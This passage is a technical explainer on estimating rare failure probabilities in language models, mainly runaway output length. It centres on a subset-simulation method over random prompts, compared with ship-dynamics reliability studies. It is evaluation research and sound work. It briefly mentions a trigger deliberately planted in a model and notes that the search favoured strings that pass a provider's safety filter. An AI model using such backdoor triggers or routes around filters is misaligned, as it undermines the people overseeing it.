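The method sets the thresholds as it goes along, so that every factor except the last is 0.1. This value is called the level probability. A smaller one would need fewer levels but more tests at each, and Zuev reports that 0.1 is close to the best choice. In RARETRAP, the procedure is:

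1. Draw 1,000 parameter vectors, turn them into prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. If at least 100 of the 1,000 prompts fail, go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, set the next threshold at about the severity of the 100th worst prompt, and keep the worst 100 as seeds.
4. Extend each seed into a chain by adding nine more parameter vectors whose prompts also reach the threshold. This takes 900 tests and gives a new set of 1,000. Return to step 2.
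5. Multiply the share of failures in the latest set by 0.1 for each threshold used.

To extend a chain, the method proposes to shift each of the 200 numbers by a random amount. It accepts a shift from z to z′ with probability

min{1, exp((z² − z′²)/2)}.

The method always accepts a move towards zero, but accepts a move from 1 to 1.5 only 54% of the time. This rule keeps the numbers normally distributed, so the estimate still applies to the original distribution of prompts. The method then runs the new prompt. If the severity is below the current threshold, the chain repeats its previous vector.

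This works well only if a modest change to z often keeps the response long. If neighbouring settings had unrelated severities, only 10% of the proposed prompts would reach the first threshold and 1% would reach the second. Most chains would then repeat their seeds, and the 900 extra tests would add little information.

GPT-OSS-20B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the reference model, gives a short worked case. Among the first 1,000 prompts, the longest 10% of responses started at 1,425 tokens. The method kept those 100 prompts and ran 900 more. In the new set of 1,000, 182 prompts reached the failure threshold of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

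0.1 × 182/1,000 = 0.0182,

after 1,900 tests.

The median response length rose from 323 tokens in the first set to 3,240 among the new prompts in the second. The same number of direct samples had a median of 329. Eshra and colleagues present such increases as evidence that the method concentrates on severe behaviour, but some of the increase occurs automatically because the sampler rejects every response below 1,425 tokens.

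### What RARETRAP found

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for long output and repetition, and two commercial models for long output only. The table shows the results for long output when Qwen3-0.6B was the reference model, so every model received prompts from the same distribution. The threshold is 20,000 tokens except in the last row. RARETRAP stops after 200 tests if at least 20 fail.

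| Model | Estimated failure probability | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 2,800 |
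| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort, threshold of 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |

The estimates span more than three orders of magnitude. They apply to gibberish prompts, which are short strings of characters from several writing systems with no clear request. A good response would briefly ask for clarification, and many of the failing models began by writing that the text was unreadable. DeepSeek's model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then continued to the length limit. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, and kept revising it. OLMo-3 ended with a long run of lion emojis.

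In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. If none of the blocked prompts counted as failures, the failure rate at high effort among the prompts that got through was about 0.12%, nearly four times the figure in the table. Comparing Sonnet with an unfiltered open model on these numbers would therefore be misleading.

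Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four configurations, two for length and two for repetition, running it five times in each. The average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling in all four, as did most of the individual estimates. This is good evidence that the sampler works at failure probabilities that direct sampling can also measure. However, the entries in the table come from single runs, which are less accurate than an average of five. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities, where they had nothing to compare with.

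### Where the saving came from

For GPT-OSS-20B, subset simulation was probably no more efficient than direct sampling. At a failure probability of 0.0182, 1,900 direct samples would contain about 35 failures and give a relative standard error of about 0.17. Even the first 1,000 prompts, which are direct samples, would contain about 18 failures. The chains add less information than the same number of independent tests because each prompt in a chain resembles the one before it.

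*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives a formula for this trade-off. With a level probability of 0.1 and well-tuned chains, the number of direct samples needed for the same accuracy, divided by the number of tests in subset simulation, is approximately

0.03 / (p · (log₁₀(1/p))²).

For p = 0.0182, the formula gives 0.03/(0.0182 × 1.74²) = 0.54, so direct sampling would need about half as many tests. The two methods need the same number of tests at a failure probability of about 0.6%. The table applies the formula to four of the results above and to a hypothetical failure probability of 10^-6.

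| Failure probability | Tests in subset simulation | Failures expected in as many direct samples | Direct samples needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 × 10^-2 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 1,900 | 35 | 1,000 |
| 3.94 × 10^-3 (Qwen3-14B) | 2,800 | 11 | 3,700 |
| 1.31 × 10^-3 (Nemotron-3.5-Lightning) | 2,800 | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 2.33 × 10^-4 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort) | 3,700 | 0.9 | 36,000 |
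| 10^-6 (hypothetical) | 5,500 | 0.0055 | 4.6 million |

Subset simulation saved tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used three intermediate thresholds, at 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 233 of the last 1,000 prompts reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1³ × 233/1,000 = 2.33 × 10^-4. At that rate, a tester who drew 3,700 direct samples would have a 42% chance of seeing no failure. The relative standard error of the subset-simulation estimate is about 0.36, so the true value could easily be 50% higher. By the formula, direct sampling would need about ten times as many tests to match that precision.

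Of the 40 cases on open models, 24 went beyond the initial 200 tests, and only six of those produced estimates below 0.6%. So in most of the experiments, direct sampling would have done at least as well with the same number of tests. The method needs far fewer tests than direct sampling only at probabilities lower than any Eshra and colleagues reached. The formula also assumes that the chains move freely, which may not be true for prompts.

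Any saving comes from both the sampler and the compression. With 200 parameters, a grid or a quadratic surrogate is impractical, but subset simulation remains practical because its number of levels depends on how rare the failure is, not on the number of parameters, d. Zuev demonstrates this with an example in which failure occurs when the sum of 1,000 independent normal variables exceeds a threshold. Subset simulation with 3,000 samples per level remained accurate at probabilities below 10^-5, where direct sampling with the same total number of samples became unreliable. The sum is an easy case because it changes smoothly and only one direction matters, but it shows that the sampler itself does not require reducing prompts to as few as 200 numbers.

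The map's clearest contribution is to give the sampler numbers it can change slightly, with a known distribution. It is unclear whether having only 200 numbers also helps, because Eshra and colleagues did not compare RARETRAP with a search over all 163,840 embedding values. Their data support the claim that the map and sampler together can estimate failure probabilities from a few thousand tests, under a specified distribution of random strings. The data do not show how often users would see the failure, or that 200 parameters capture what determines response length.

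### Changing the projection, the length and d

Eshra and colleagues also tried a simpler map that ignores how the token embeddings are arranged. It multiplies z by a random matrix and then picks the nearest tokens, as in an earlier study of attacks. They fed the same 100 random vectors through both maps, using each tested model's own embeddings. The table shows response lengths in tokens, capped at 20,003.

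| Model | Median, RARETRAP's map | Median, plain map | 95th percentile, RARETRAP's map | 95th percentile, plain map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 950 | 927 | 20,003 | 1,938 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20,003 | 2,369 | 20,003 | 20,003 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 20,003 | 592 | 20,003 | 843 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 70 | 125 | 591 | 811 |

Using the embedding geometry produced longer responses in three of the four models, so RARETRAP's map is better for finding over-long output in those models. It is not more accurate, because the two maps define different prompt distributions with different failure probabilities. The comparison also can't show which part of the geometry matters, because the plain map changes the centre, shape and scale of the distribution at once.

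The prompt length L and the number of parameters d change the distribution too. For DeepSeek's model, the failure probability stayed between 13.5% and 39.5% in all the settings tried. For Qwen3-14B, it varied much more:

| L | d | Qwen3-14B's own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.48% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 200 | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| 80 | 200 | 0.79% | 0.086% |
| 40 | 100 | No estimate | 0.077% |
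| 40 | 400 | 1.3% | 0.55% |

Estimation error may explain some of these differences. Calculated with the formula for subset simulation, the error is roughly a quarter of the estimate for probabilities near 0.4%. That is too small to explain the twelvefold drop between L = 20 and L = 80 with Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, or the sevenfold rise between d = 100 and d = 400. Eshra and colleagues advise testers to keep L and d fixed when comparing models.

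The number of parameters, d, also sets the scale of the map. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the average squared distance between e_ℓ and the mean embedding is d/4,096 of the corresponding figure for real tokens. With d = 200, e_ℓ typically lies only 22% as far from the mean as real tokens do. Raising d from 100 to 400 doubles that distance, which changes how often each token is the nearest one. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of having more parameters to search.

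The missing estimate comes from a stalled run with d = 100 and Qwen3-14B's own embeddings. The run used 5,500 tests, and its successive thresholds were 275, 275, 312, 569, 626 and 20,003 tokens, with no change between the first two.

Ties can cause this. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are exactly 275 tokens long and 20 are longer. The 100th longest response has 275 tokens, so the method sets the threshold there and multiplies the estimate by 0.1. But 320 responses reach that threshold, so the correct factor is 0.32. In the next set, every response has at least 275 tokens and about 94% have exactly 275. The threshold stays at 275, and the method multiplies by 0.1 again, although the correct factor is 1. After two levels, the estimate is 32 times too low.

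Ties arise when different prompts get responses of the same length, or when many parameter settings produce the same prompt. The second cause seems more likely in the stalled run, because the parallel run for repetition stalled twice even though its score is so fine-grained that different responses would rarely match exactly. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimates and that their program does not correct for them. For the stalled run, multiplying by 0.1 five times would have given a failure probability of at most 10^-5, compared with 0.33% at d = 200.

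## Failures that depend on features left out of the description

RARETRAP's 200 parameters determine every token of a prompt. A shorter description, such as topic and length, fits many prompts, and the model may respond to them very differently. Hidden variation is the difference in severity between inputs with the same parameter values. It matters for rare failures because a few inputs can fail even when nearly all others with the same values are harmless.

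The same difficulty arises with wind turbines. Engineers describe ten minutes of wind by its average speed and turbulence, but many different wind fields share the same two values, as Pires, Moustapha and colleagues point out in *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators* (2024). Each field bends the turbine's blades by a different amount, so the same speed and turbulence can produce a range of severities. Engineers sometimes omit variables on purpose. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) keeps only the parameters a designer can choose and treats everything else as noise.

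### What the average severity leaves out

Let z be the parameters of an input, and let p(z) be the share of inputs with those parameters that fail:

p(z) = P[ s ≥ τ | z ].

The overall failure probability is the average of p(z) over all settings, weighted by how often each one occurs:

p = E[ p(Z) ] = ∫ p(z) f(z) dz,

where f(z) is the probability density of the parameters. This holds for any choice of parameters, however poor.

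The error comes from the surrogate. An ordinary surrogate predicts m(z), the average severity at each setting. If the tester counts a setting as failing when its average reaches the threshold, the estimate is

p_mean = P[ m(Z) ≥ τ ].

p_mean treats every input at a setting as average, so it misses failures at settings with a harmless average and counts passing inputs as failures at settings with a dangerous one. When failures are rare, most inputs come from settings with harmless averages, so p_mean is usually too low.

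Gong and Pan (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian experimental design for estimation of extreme-event probability*, give an example with one parameter, x, which is normally distributed with mean 5 and variance 1. At each x, the severity is also normally distributed, with

mean m(x) = (x − 5)² and standard deviation γ(x) = 0.1 + 0.1x².

An input fails if its severity exceeds 9. The mean severity exceeds 9 only when x is below 2 or above 8, more than three standard deviations from the centre of x's distribution, so p_mean is 0.0027.

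The table shows what this misses.

| x | Mean severity | Standard deviation | Share of inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 4 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 16 | 8.2 | 80% |

At x = 7, the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so 16% of inputs fail, although p_mean counts none of them. Values near 7 are also about twelve times as common as values near 8. The full calculation is

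p = ∫ Φ( (m(x) − 9) / γ(x) ) f(x) dx,

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Numerical integration gives 0.0161, six times the estimate from the mean. About seven-eighths of the failures occur at settings where the mean is below the threshold.

### The ship experiment

Describing waves by the height and length of a wave group also omits some features. Gong and Pan (2022) list three in *Effects of varying initial conditions of ship encountering wave groups*: the phases of the waves (where the crests fall within the group), changes in wave frequency within the group, and the ship's motion as it enters the group. A ship that is already rolling may roll much further than one that enters the same group upright and still.

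To measure the effect of these omissions, they needed the correct answer, so they computed the ship's roll with a single equation that was fast enough to simulate a continuous sea for eight million wave periods, or almost four years. They repeated the experiment with four wave spectra and three strengths of parametric excitation, an effect in which passing waves alternately increase and decrease the ship's resistance to rolling and so build up a large roll.

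They then estimated the probability of a large roll from separate wave groups, setting the ship's motion as it entered each group in one of three ways. The first method started the ship at rest. The second drew the starting motion from moments in an earlier simulation of the same sea. The third started the simulation two wave groups earlier, so the motion could develop before the ship reached the group of interest.

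| Starting motion | Average of the largest roll | Spread of the largest roll | Probability of a large roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Accurate | None | Far too low |
| Drawn from an earlier simulation | Too high when parametric excitation was weak | Too high when parametric excitation was weak | Usually closer |
| Developed over two earlier groups | Accurate | Accurate | Almost identical to the full simulation |

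Starting the ship at rest gave the right average but badly underestimated the probability of large rolls in all 12 cases. Parametric rolling can build up over several wave groups, and resetting the ship to rest before each one prevents this. Drawing the starting motion from an earlier simulation erred in the other direction, because some draws came from the middle of a wave group, when the ship was already rolling more than it would on entry.

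The last method matched the full simulation even though it still left out the phases and the frequency changes. Gong and Pan rebuilt each group's waves from its height and length, using one fixed frequency and phase. In these 12 cases, the phases and frequency changes therefore had little effect on the probability of a large roll.

Gong and Pan had expected the starting motion to matter most, but only the comparison with the full simulation confirmed that the other two features could be ignored. They could not have learned this from the height and length of a group, or from the average roll, which was accurate even when the probability was far too low.

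An omitted feature can also matter more in one system than in another. Gong, Siavelis and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient computation of temporal exceeding probability of ship responses*, also started the ship at rest in every group, but their estimate of the fraction of time spent beyond a given roll angle was about 20% too high. Damping probably explains part of the difference. For small rolls, leftover motion shrinks to about a third in 6 seconds with their damping coefficient of 0.35. With the coefficient of 0.01 in Gong and Pan's 12 cases, this takes 200 seconds, or about 13 wave periods, so the ship's earlier motion matters much more. Gong, Siavelis and colleagues warn that the error won't always be an overestimate.

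### Keeping the history costs parameters

An engineer could include the ship's earlier motion by describing a longer stretch of sea, but this takes more parameters. Guth and Sapsis examine this trade-off in *Wave episode based Gaussian process regression for extreme event statistics in ship dynamics* (*Ocean Engineering*, 2022). They describe short stretches of sea, called wave episodes, by the coefficients of a Karhunen–Loève expansion, which builds a random wave record from fixed shapes, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. A short episode needs few coefficients, but the ship's response still contains transient effects from how the simulation began. A longer episode gives these effects time to die away but has more parameters than the surrogate can easily learn from.

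Testers of chatbots face a similar choice. The response to a message can depend on the whole conversation before it, so describing only the last message leaves out the earlier ones, which are the equivalent of the ship's motion on entry. Describing every earlier message would require the many parameters that the tester was trying to avoid.

### A surrogate that learns the spread

The alternative is to keep the short description and estimate how much severity varies at each setting. In their 2021 study, Gong and Pan do this with two linked Gaussian processes. One predicts the average severity m(z), and the other predicts g(z), the logarithm of the variance. The surrogate treats severity at z as normally distributed with that mean and variance, so its estimate of the share of failures is

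p(z) = Φ( (m(z) − τ) / e^(g(z)/2) ).

The surrogate can estimate the variance at a setting without repeated runs there. If the runs near that setting scatter widely around the fitted mean, it estimates a large variance.

The rule for choosing the next run also changes. The U rule of Šehić and colleagues looks for a predicted severity close to the threshold. Gong and Pan instead choose the setting with the largest value of

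(uncertainty of p(z)) × f(z),

which favours common settings where the share of failures is still unclear. In the one-parameter example, most of the chosen runs were near x = 6.5, where the average severity is only 2.25. After 40 initial runs and 20 chosen ones, the estimate was on average within about 5% of the exact value.

A standard Gaussian process can include noise, but only with the same variance at every setting. When Gong and Pan used one as the surrogate, the estimate settled at three times the exact value, however many runs they added. A constant standard deviation of about 4.5 would produce this error. At x = 5, the most common value, the true standard deviation is only 2.6, and raising it to 4.5 increases the share of failures from 0.03% to more than 2%. Ignoring the spread altogether gives an estimate of one sixth of the exact value in this example.

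Gong and Pan also used the surrogate in their 2022 ship experiment, together with the method that starts two wave groups earlier. The table shows the average estimate over 100 repetitions of 120 runs each. The figures in brackets are the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average.

| Wave spectrum | Roll angle in radians | Full simulation | Surrogate | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
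| Narrowest | 0.7 | 0.0421 | 0.0416 (5%) | 0.0420 (44%) |
| Wider | 0.9 | 0.0172 | 0.0174 (8%) | 0.0156 (67%) |
| Widest of the bell-shaped spectra | 1.0 | 0.0232 | 0.0233 (8%) | 0.0242 (61%) |
| Realistic, with more short waves | 1.05 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 (12%) | 0.0105 (101%) |

Direct sampling would need roughly 7,000 to 9,000 runs to be as consistent as the surrogate was with 120. This is good evidence that two parameters can be enough even when they leave out a feature with a large effect. The result depends on giving the missing feature a realistic value in every run, which Gong and Pan did by simulating the earlier groups. If they had started every ship at rest, runs with the same two parameters would not have varied, and the surrogate would have had no variation to capture.

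### What the remedy costs

Fitting the two linked Gaussian processes takes only about twice as long as fitting a standard one. The need for more runs is a bigger drawback, because a variance is harder to estimate than a mean. A standard deviation estimated from 20 runs at one setting has a typical error of about 16%, which can greatly change the estimated rate of rare failures. If the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, about 3 inputs in 100,000 fail. Underestimating the standard deviation by 16% lowers the estimate to about 1 in a million.

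The surrogate also assumes that severity is normally distributed at each setting. Gong and Pan checked this for the ship by collecting the largest rolls from many wave groups of the same height and length. The distributions looked normal at both settings they examined, but they had to simulate five million wave periods for the check, which would be impractical with a slow model.

*AL-SPCE* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate that doesn't need this assumption. The surrogate adds one artificial random input to stand for everything the parameters leave out, and fits a polynomial in the parameters and this input. The severity at a setting can then have almost any distribution, including one with two peaks. Like Gong and Pan, Pires and colleagues use the surrogate to decide where to run the model next.

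One of their tests used a simulated epidemic in a population of 2,000 people. Four parameters set the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people and the rates of infection and recovery, and chance determines the rest. A run fails if the number of new infections exceeds a threshold. They estimated the failure probability at 7.51 × 10^-4 from 100 million direct runs. Their method gave a median estimate of 5.64 × 10^-4 after 250 runs and 6.93 × 10^-4 after 2,000. The 15 repetitions with 2,000 runs differed by only about 4.5%, but their median was 8% too low.

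The method uses its first runs to find where the hidden variation is large. Pires and colleagues suggest that small regions of the parameter space have an unusual spread of outcomes, and that the method can miss them if none of those runs falls there. Spreading all 2,000 runs evenly covers such regions better, but the median estimate was about twice the true value and the results were much less consistent.

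### A date format in one prompt in 1,000

Suppose a tester describes prompts by topic and length. In one topic, one prompt in 1,000 contains a date in a format that makes the model write until it reaches the 20,000-token limit. Responses to the other prompts average about 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. The tester sets the failure threshold at 20,000 tokens and runs 20 prompts from the topic.

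The chance that at least one of them contains the date format is

1 − 0.999^20 = 0.02.

In the other 98% of cases, the tester sees 20 ordinary responses. A surrogate that learns the spread would estimate a mean of about 400 and a standard deviation of about 100, which puts the threshold 196 standard deviations above the mean. It would predict a failure probability of almost zero, which would not direct the search back to the topic.

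More data would not fix a surrogate that assumes a normal distribution. The topic's true mean is about 420 tokens and its true standard deviation is about 630, because the rare long responses contribute most of the variance. Even with these exact figures, the surrogate would predict a failure probability of practically zero, since the threshold is 31 standard deviations above the mean. A surrogate that allows two peaks could represent the topic correctly, but only after a test had produced a long response.

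The chance of that depends on how common the feature is.

| Share of prompts with the feature | Chance that 20 tests include one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

If 0.1% of the prompts in a topic trigger the failure, a tester needs about 3,000 tests within that topic for a 95% chance of finding it. If there are 100 equally common topics and the tester doesn't know which one contains the failure, running 3,000 prompts in each takes 300,000 tests. The overall failure probability is 10^-5, so direct sampling without any description would take just as many, and describing prompts by topic and length saves no tests here.

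The example is invented, but date formats do affect language models. A model may split a date such as 20261205 into tokens that don't line up with the year, month and day. *Date Fragments* (2025) compared six formats and six models and found that accuracy was generally higher for formats that split cleanly, such as those with slashes or dashes. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect depends on the language. In date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. A tester who checked only English prompts might reasonably leave date format out of the description and miss its effect in Hausa. Both studies measured wrong answers, so they don't show that a date format can cause endless output.

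A long description can omit such details too. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used text embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, even though 2% growth and 20% growth mean very different things. An embedding of 1,024 numbers may therefore place two prompts close together even when they differ in the one number or date that decides whether the language model fails.

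### When learning the spread helps

Learning the spread works when the omitted feature varies in nearly every input and changes severity by degrees, as the ship's starting motion does. Every ship enters a wave group with some motion, so a few dozen runs show roughly how much it matters, and the moderately large rolls provide information about the very large ones.

This approach doesn't work for a feature that is usually absent and causes a sudden failure when present. In the date example, the ordinary prompts contain no information about the failure, so even a better statistical model could not predict it from them. The same is true of a trigger that someone has deliberately planted in a model.

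Many features probably lie between these extremes. If a request for a complete list makes some responses longer and a few endless, the tester can treat the longer ones as a warning even if no tested prompt has failed. The warning is useful only if response lengths form a continuous range, and Eshra and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B suggest that they sometimes don't.

### Checks for a missing feature

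The most direct check is to run several different prompts with the same parameter values. The variance of severity splits into two parts:

Var(s) = Var( m(Z) ) + E[ Var(s | Z) ].

The last term is the hidden variation. The tester can estimate it from pairs of prompts with matching parameters, since half the average squared difference within pairs equals the average variance at a setting. If the total variance is 40,000 and the estimate from the pairs is 30,000, the parameters explain a quarter of the variation. With greedy decoding, the whole difference within a pair comes from omitted features, but random decoding adds chance variation, which the tester can measure by running the same prompt more than once and then subtract.

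This check detects common features well but can miss rare ones. In the date example, a few dozen pairs from the affected topic would most likely contain no failing prompt. With a long embedding, no two prompts match exactly, so the tester has to compare near neighbours and accept that some of the difference in results comes from the parameters.

Comparing the surrogate's estimate with direct sampling can reveal a missing feature that the tester hasn't thought of. In Gong and Pan's one-parameter example, the estimate from the mean is about 3 failures in 1,000 random inputs, while the true average is 16, a difference that would be easy to see. For a failure probability of 10^-5, the same check takes hundreds of thousands of tests. The tester can use a lower threshold, where failures are more common, but agreement there is weaker evidence because errors can be larger at the original threshold.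 In the ship experiment, for example, starting at rest caused the largest errors at high roll angles.

The tester can also describe the same prompts with a second set of features and spread the tests across those. Suppose the second description records which of ten date formats a prompt contains. Testing two prompts per format still takes 20 tests, but the chance of finding the failure rises from 2% to 100%. The pool must be large enough to contain every format, and computing the extra feature for every prompt takes far less work than running the model.

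For common failures, the tester can compare failing and passing prompts that have similar parameters and check whether the second set of features separates them. After finding a single failure, they can change one feature at a time and rerun the prompt. If rewriting the date in another format stops the endless output, date format belongs in the description. If no change makes a difference, the cause may be a feature that both descriptions omit.

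## Failing prompts that the generator cannot produce

In the date example, the failing prompts had the same topic and length as many harmless ones, so a tester who kept running prompts on that topic would eventually have found a failing one. With a generator map, a failing prompt may not correspond to any parameter setting, and then more tests don't help. The prompts that a generator map can produce are its reachable prompts. The juggling template of Kim and colleagues reaches about 100,000 prompts, all about a juggler, so even a million runs would not show whether the model fails on requests for JSON.

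A generator may also be able to produce a prompt, but with a probability so low that no feasible test would include it. Both problems affect RARETRAP, which turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens.

### The region that belongs to each prompt

RARETRAP computes a point e_ℓ for each position ℓ and picks the token with the nearest embedding. Token a beats token b at that position when

|e_ℓ − E(a)|² < |e_ℓ − E(b)|².

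The squared length of e_ℓ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality in the parameters z, so the boundary between two tokens is a plane through the parameter space. A token is chosen at a position when it satisfies this inequality against every other token, so the settings that produce it form a region with flat sides. A whole prompt needs the right token at all 40 positions, so its region is the overlap of 40 such regions. Eshra and colleagues prove that these overlaps divide up the whole parameter space. A prompt's probability is the chance that z lands in its region. If several token sequences spell the same text, their probabilities add up.

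The earlier example with the three tokens "red", "tree" and "on" shows how a prompt can have no region. Two positions allow nine prompts, but the generator never produces "tree red". "Tree" can be chosen for the first position only if z₁ is negative, and "red" can be chosen for the second only if z₂ is negative. When both are negative, "tree" scores higher than "on" in the first position only if |z₁| > 1.3|z₂|, and "red" scores higher than "on" in the second only if |z₂| > 1.3|z₁|. No values of z₁ and z₂ satisfy both conditions. The other eight prompts have regions, but the one for "red on" is a tiny triangle near the origin, with a probability of about 1 in 5,000.

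A tester can do the same check for a real prompt without running the tested model. The conditions for one 40-token sequence are about two million linear inequalities in 200 unknowns, and linear programming can determine whether any z satisfies them all.

### Counting the reachable prompts

The number of boundary planes limits the number of regions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 × 10^9 pairs, and each pair has one plane at each of the 40 positions, which makes about 5 × 10^10 planes. In d dimensions, n planes create at most

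C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j planes from n. Three lines, for example, cut a sheet of paper into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. For d = 10, the last term dominates and is roughly (5 × 10^10)^10 / 10!, or 3 × 10^100. A map of this kind with ten parameters can therefore reach fewer than one in 10^87 of the 10^188 possible prompts.

This bound is too generous, because the plane between two tokens has no effect where a third token is nearer. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, found the exact maximum for maxout units, parts of a neural network that compare several linear functions and output the largest. Picking the nearest token is a comparison of this kind. With L positions, their formula allows at most

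Σ C(L, j) · (K − 1)^j, summed from j = 0 to d,

token sequences.

| Parameters d | Limit from counting planes | Limit from the maxout formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^100 | 8 × 10^55 |
| 20 | No restriction | 10^105 |
| 39 | No restriction | 7 × 10^184 |
| 40 or more | No restriction | No restriction |

At RARETRAP's d = 200, neither bound rules out any prompts, but some prompts may still be unreachable. In the three-token example, the formula of Montúfar and colleagues allows all nine prompts, but only eight have a region.

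A search can find failures even when the generator can produce only a small share of all prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 failed and the failures were scattered evenly, 8 × 10^55 reachable prompts would include about 8 × 10^51 failures. But the search misses failures that share a feature the reachable prompts lack.

With 200 parameters, the generator misses some prompts in practice because their probability is too low. A region that lies entirely beyond a plane at distance 6 from the origin has a probability below 10^-9, and at distance 10 it is below 10^-23. RARETRAP's map makes tokens with unusual embeddings even less likely. When embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the points it produces typically lie only 22% as far from the average embedding as real tokens do, so tokens near the average come up often and distant ones rarely. In the three-token example, "on" is nearest to the average, and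 if the points were close enough to the average, almost every prompt would be "on on".

Multiplying these distances by about 4.5 would restore the original spread on average. Eshra and colleagues show that this rescaling would change the probability of each prompt but not which prompts the generator can produce, because it moves all the boundaries towards the origin by the same factor. They did not use the rescaling in their experiments.

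### Changing only the reference model

The regions depend on the reference model's embeddings, so changing the reference model changes the probabilities of the same prompts. The table shows the estimated probability of an output of at least 20,000 tokens with embeddings from the tested model and with embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Tested model | Its own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
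| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the two estimates differ by a factor of 59, far more than estimation error could explain. Neither reference model gives consistently higher estimates. The estimates nearly agree for Qwen3-14B, which has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B, and differ most for Nemotron and GPT-OSS-20B, which have vocabularies unrelated to that of Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the difference may come from the random matrices in the map, because a reference model with a different embedding length needs new matrices.

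Using the same reference model for all tested models makes the comparison fair, but the result can still depend on the choice of reference model. With Qwen3-0.6B as the reference, the estimated probabilities of severe repetition were nearly equal, at 5.7% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 5.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the estimates were 0.61% and 0.088%, a sevenfold difference.

Each of these figures therefore depends on the reference model as well as the tested model. Eshra and colleagues argue that severe behaviour from a well-aligned model should be rare under every such distribution. By that standard, a high estimate with any reference model is a reason to look for a defect, but a low estimate with one of them is only weak evidence that the tested model is well aligned.

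### Random strings and ordinary requests

Sentences are very rare under all these distributions. Even with ten plausible tokens at each position, a string drawn uniformly from all possible prompts would have only a 10^-148 probability of making sense. RARETRAP doesn't draw uniformly, but nothing in its map favours grammatical prompts. Each token is as likely at the first position as at the last, whereas in real prompts a question mark is much more common at the end.

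The safety filter blocked 73% of the strings sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that these strings are unusual, since a service that blocked anywhere near that share of its users' messages would be useless. The blocked share fell to about 30% by the fourth level of subset simulation. A blocked prompt cannot produce a long response, so the search favored strings that pass the filter. The estimate therefore partly measures which strings the filter lets through.

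Some of the failures depend on the strings being unreadable. DeepSeek's model, for example, used up its budget trying to work out the codes of individual characters, which an ordinary question would not require. Other failures could plausibly follow a normal prompt. Mistral's model made up a user's request for an overview of US history, answered it, and continued the imaginary conversation to the length limit. Eshra and colleagues did not test whether such failures also occur with readable prompts.

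An ordinary request can cause a failure that RARETRAP would practically never find. For example, the loops that Chen and Wang found in Qwen3-4B's structured output are a common failure for users who want JSON, but a random string is very unlikely to contain a request for JSON.

### A failure tied to one phrase

Suppose a model writes endlessly only when the prompt contains one exact phrase of n tokens. If each token were drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of K tokens, the chance that a 40-token prompt contains the phrase would be about (41 − n)/K^n.

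| Length of the phrase | Chance per prompt | Prompts for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10^-8 | 190 million |
| 3 tokens | 3 × 10^-13 | 10^13 |
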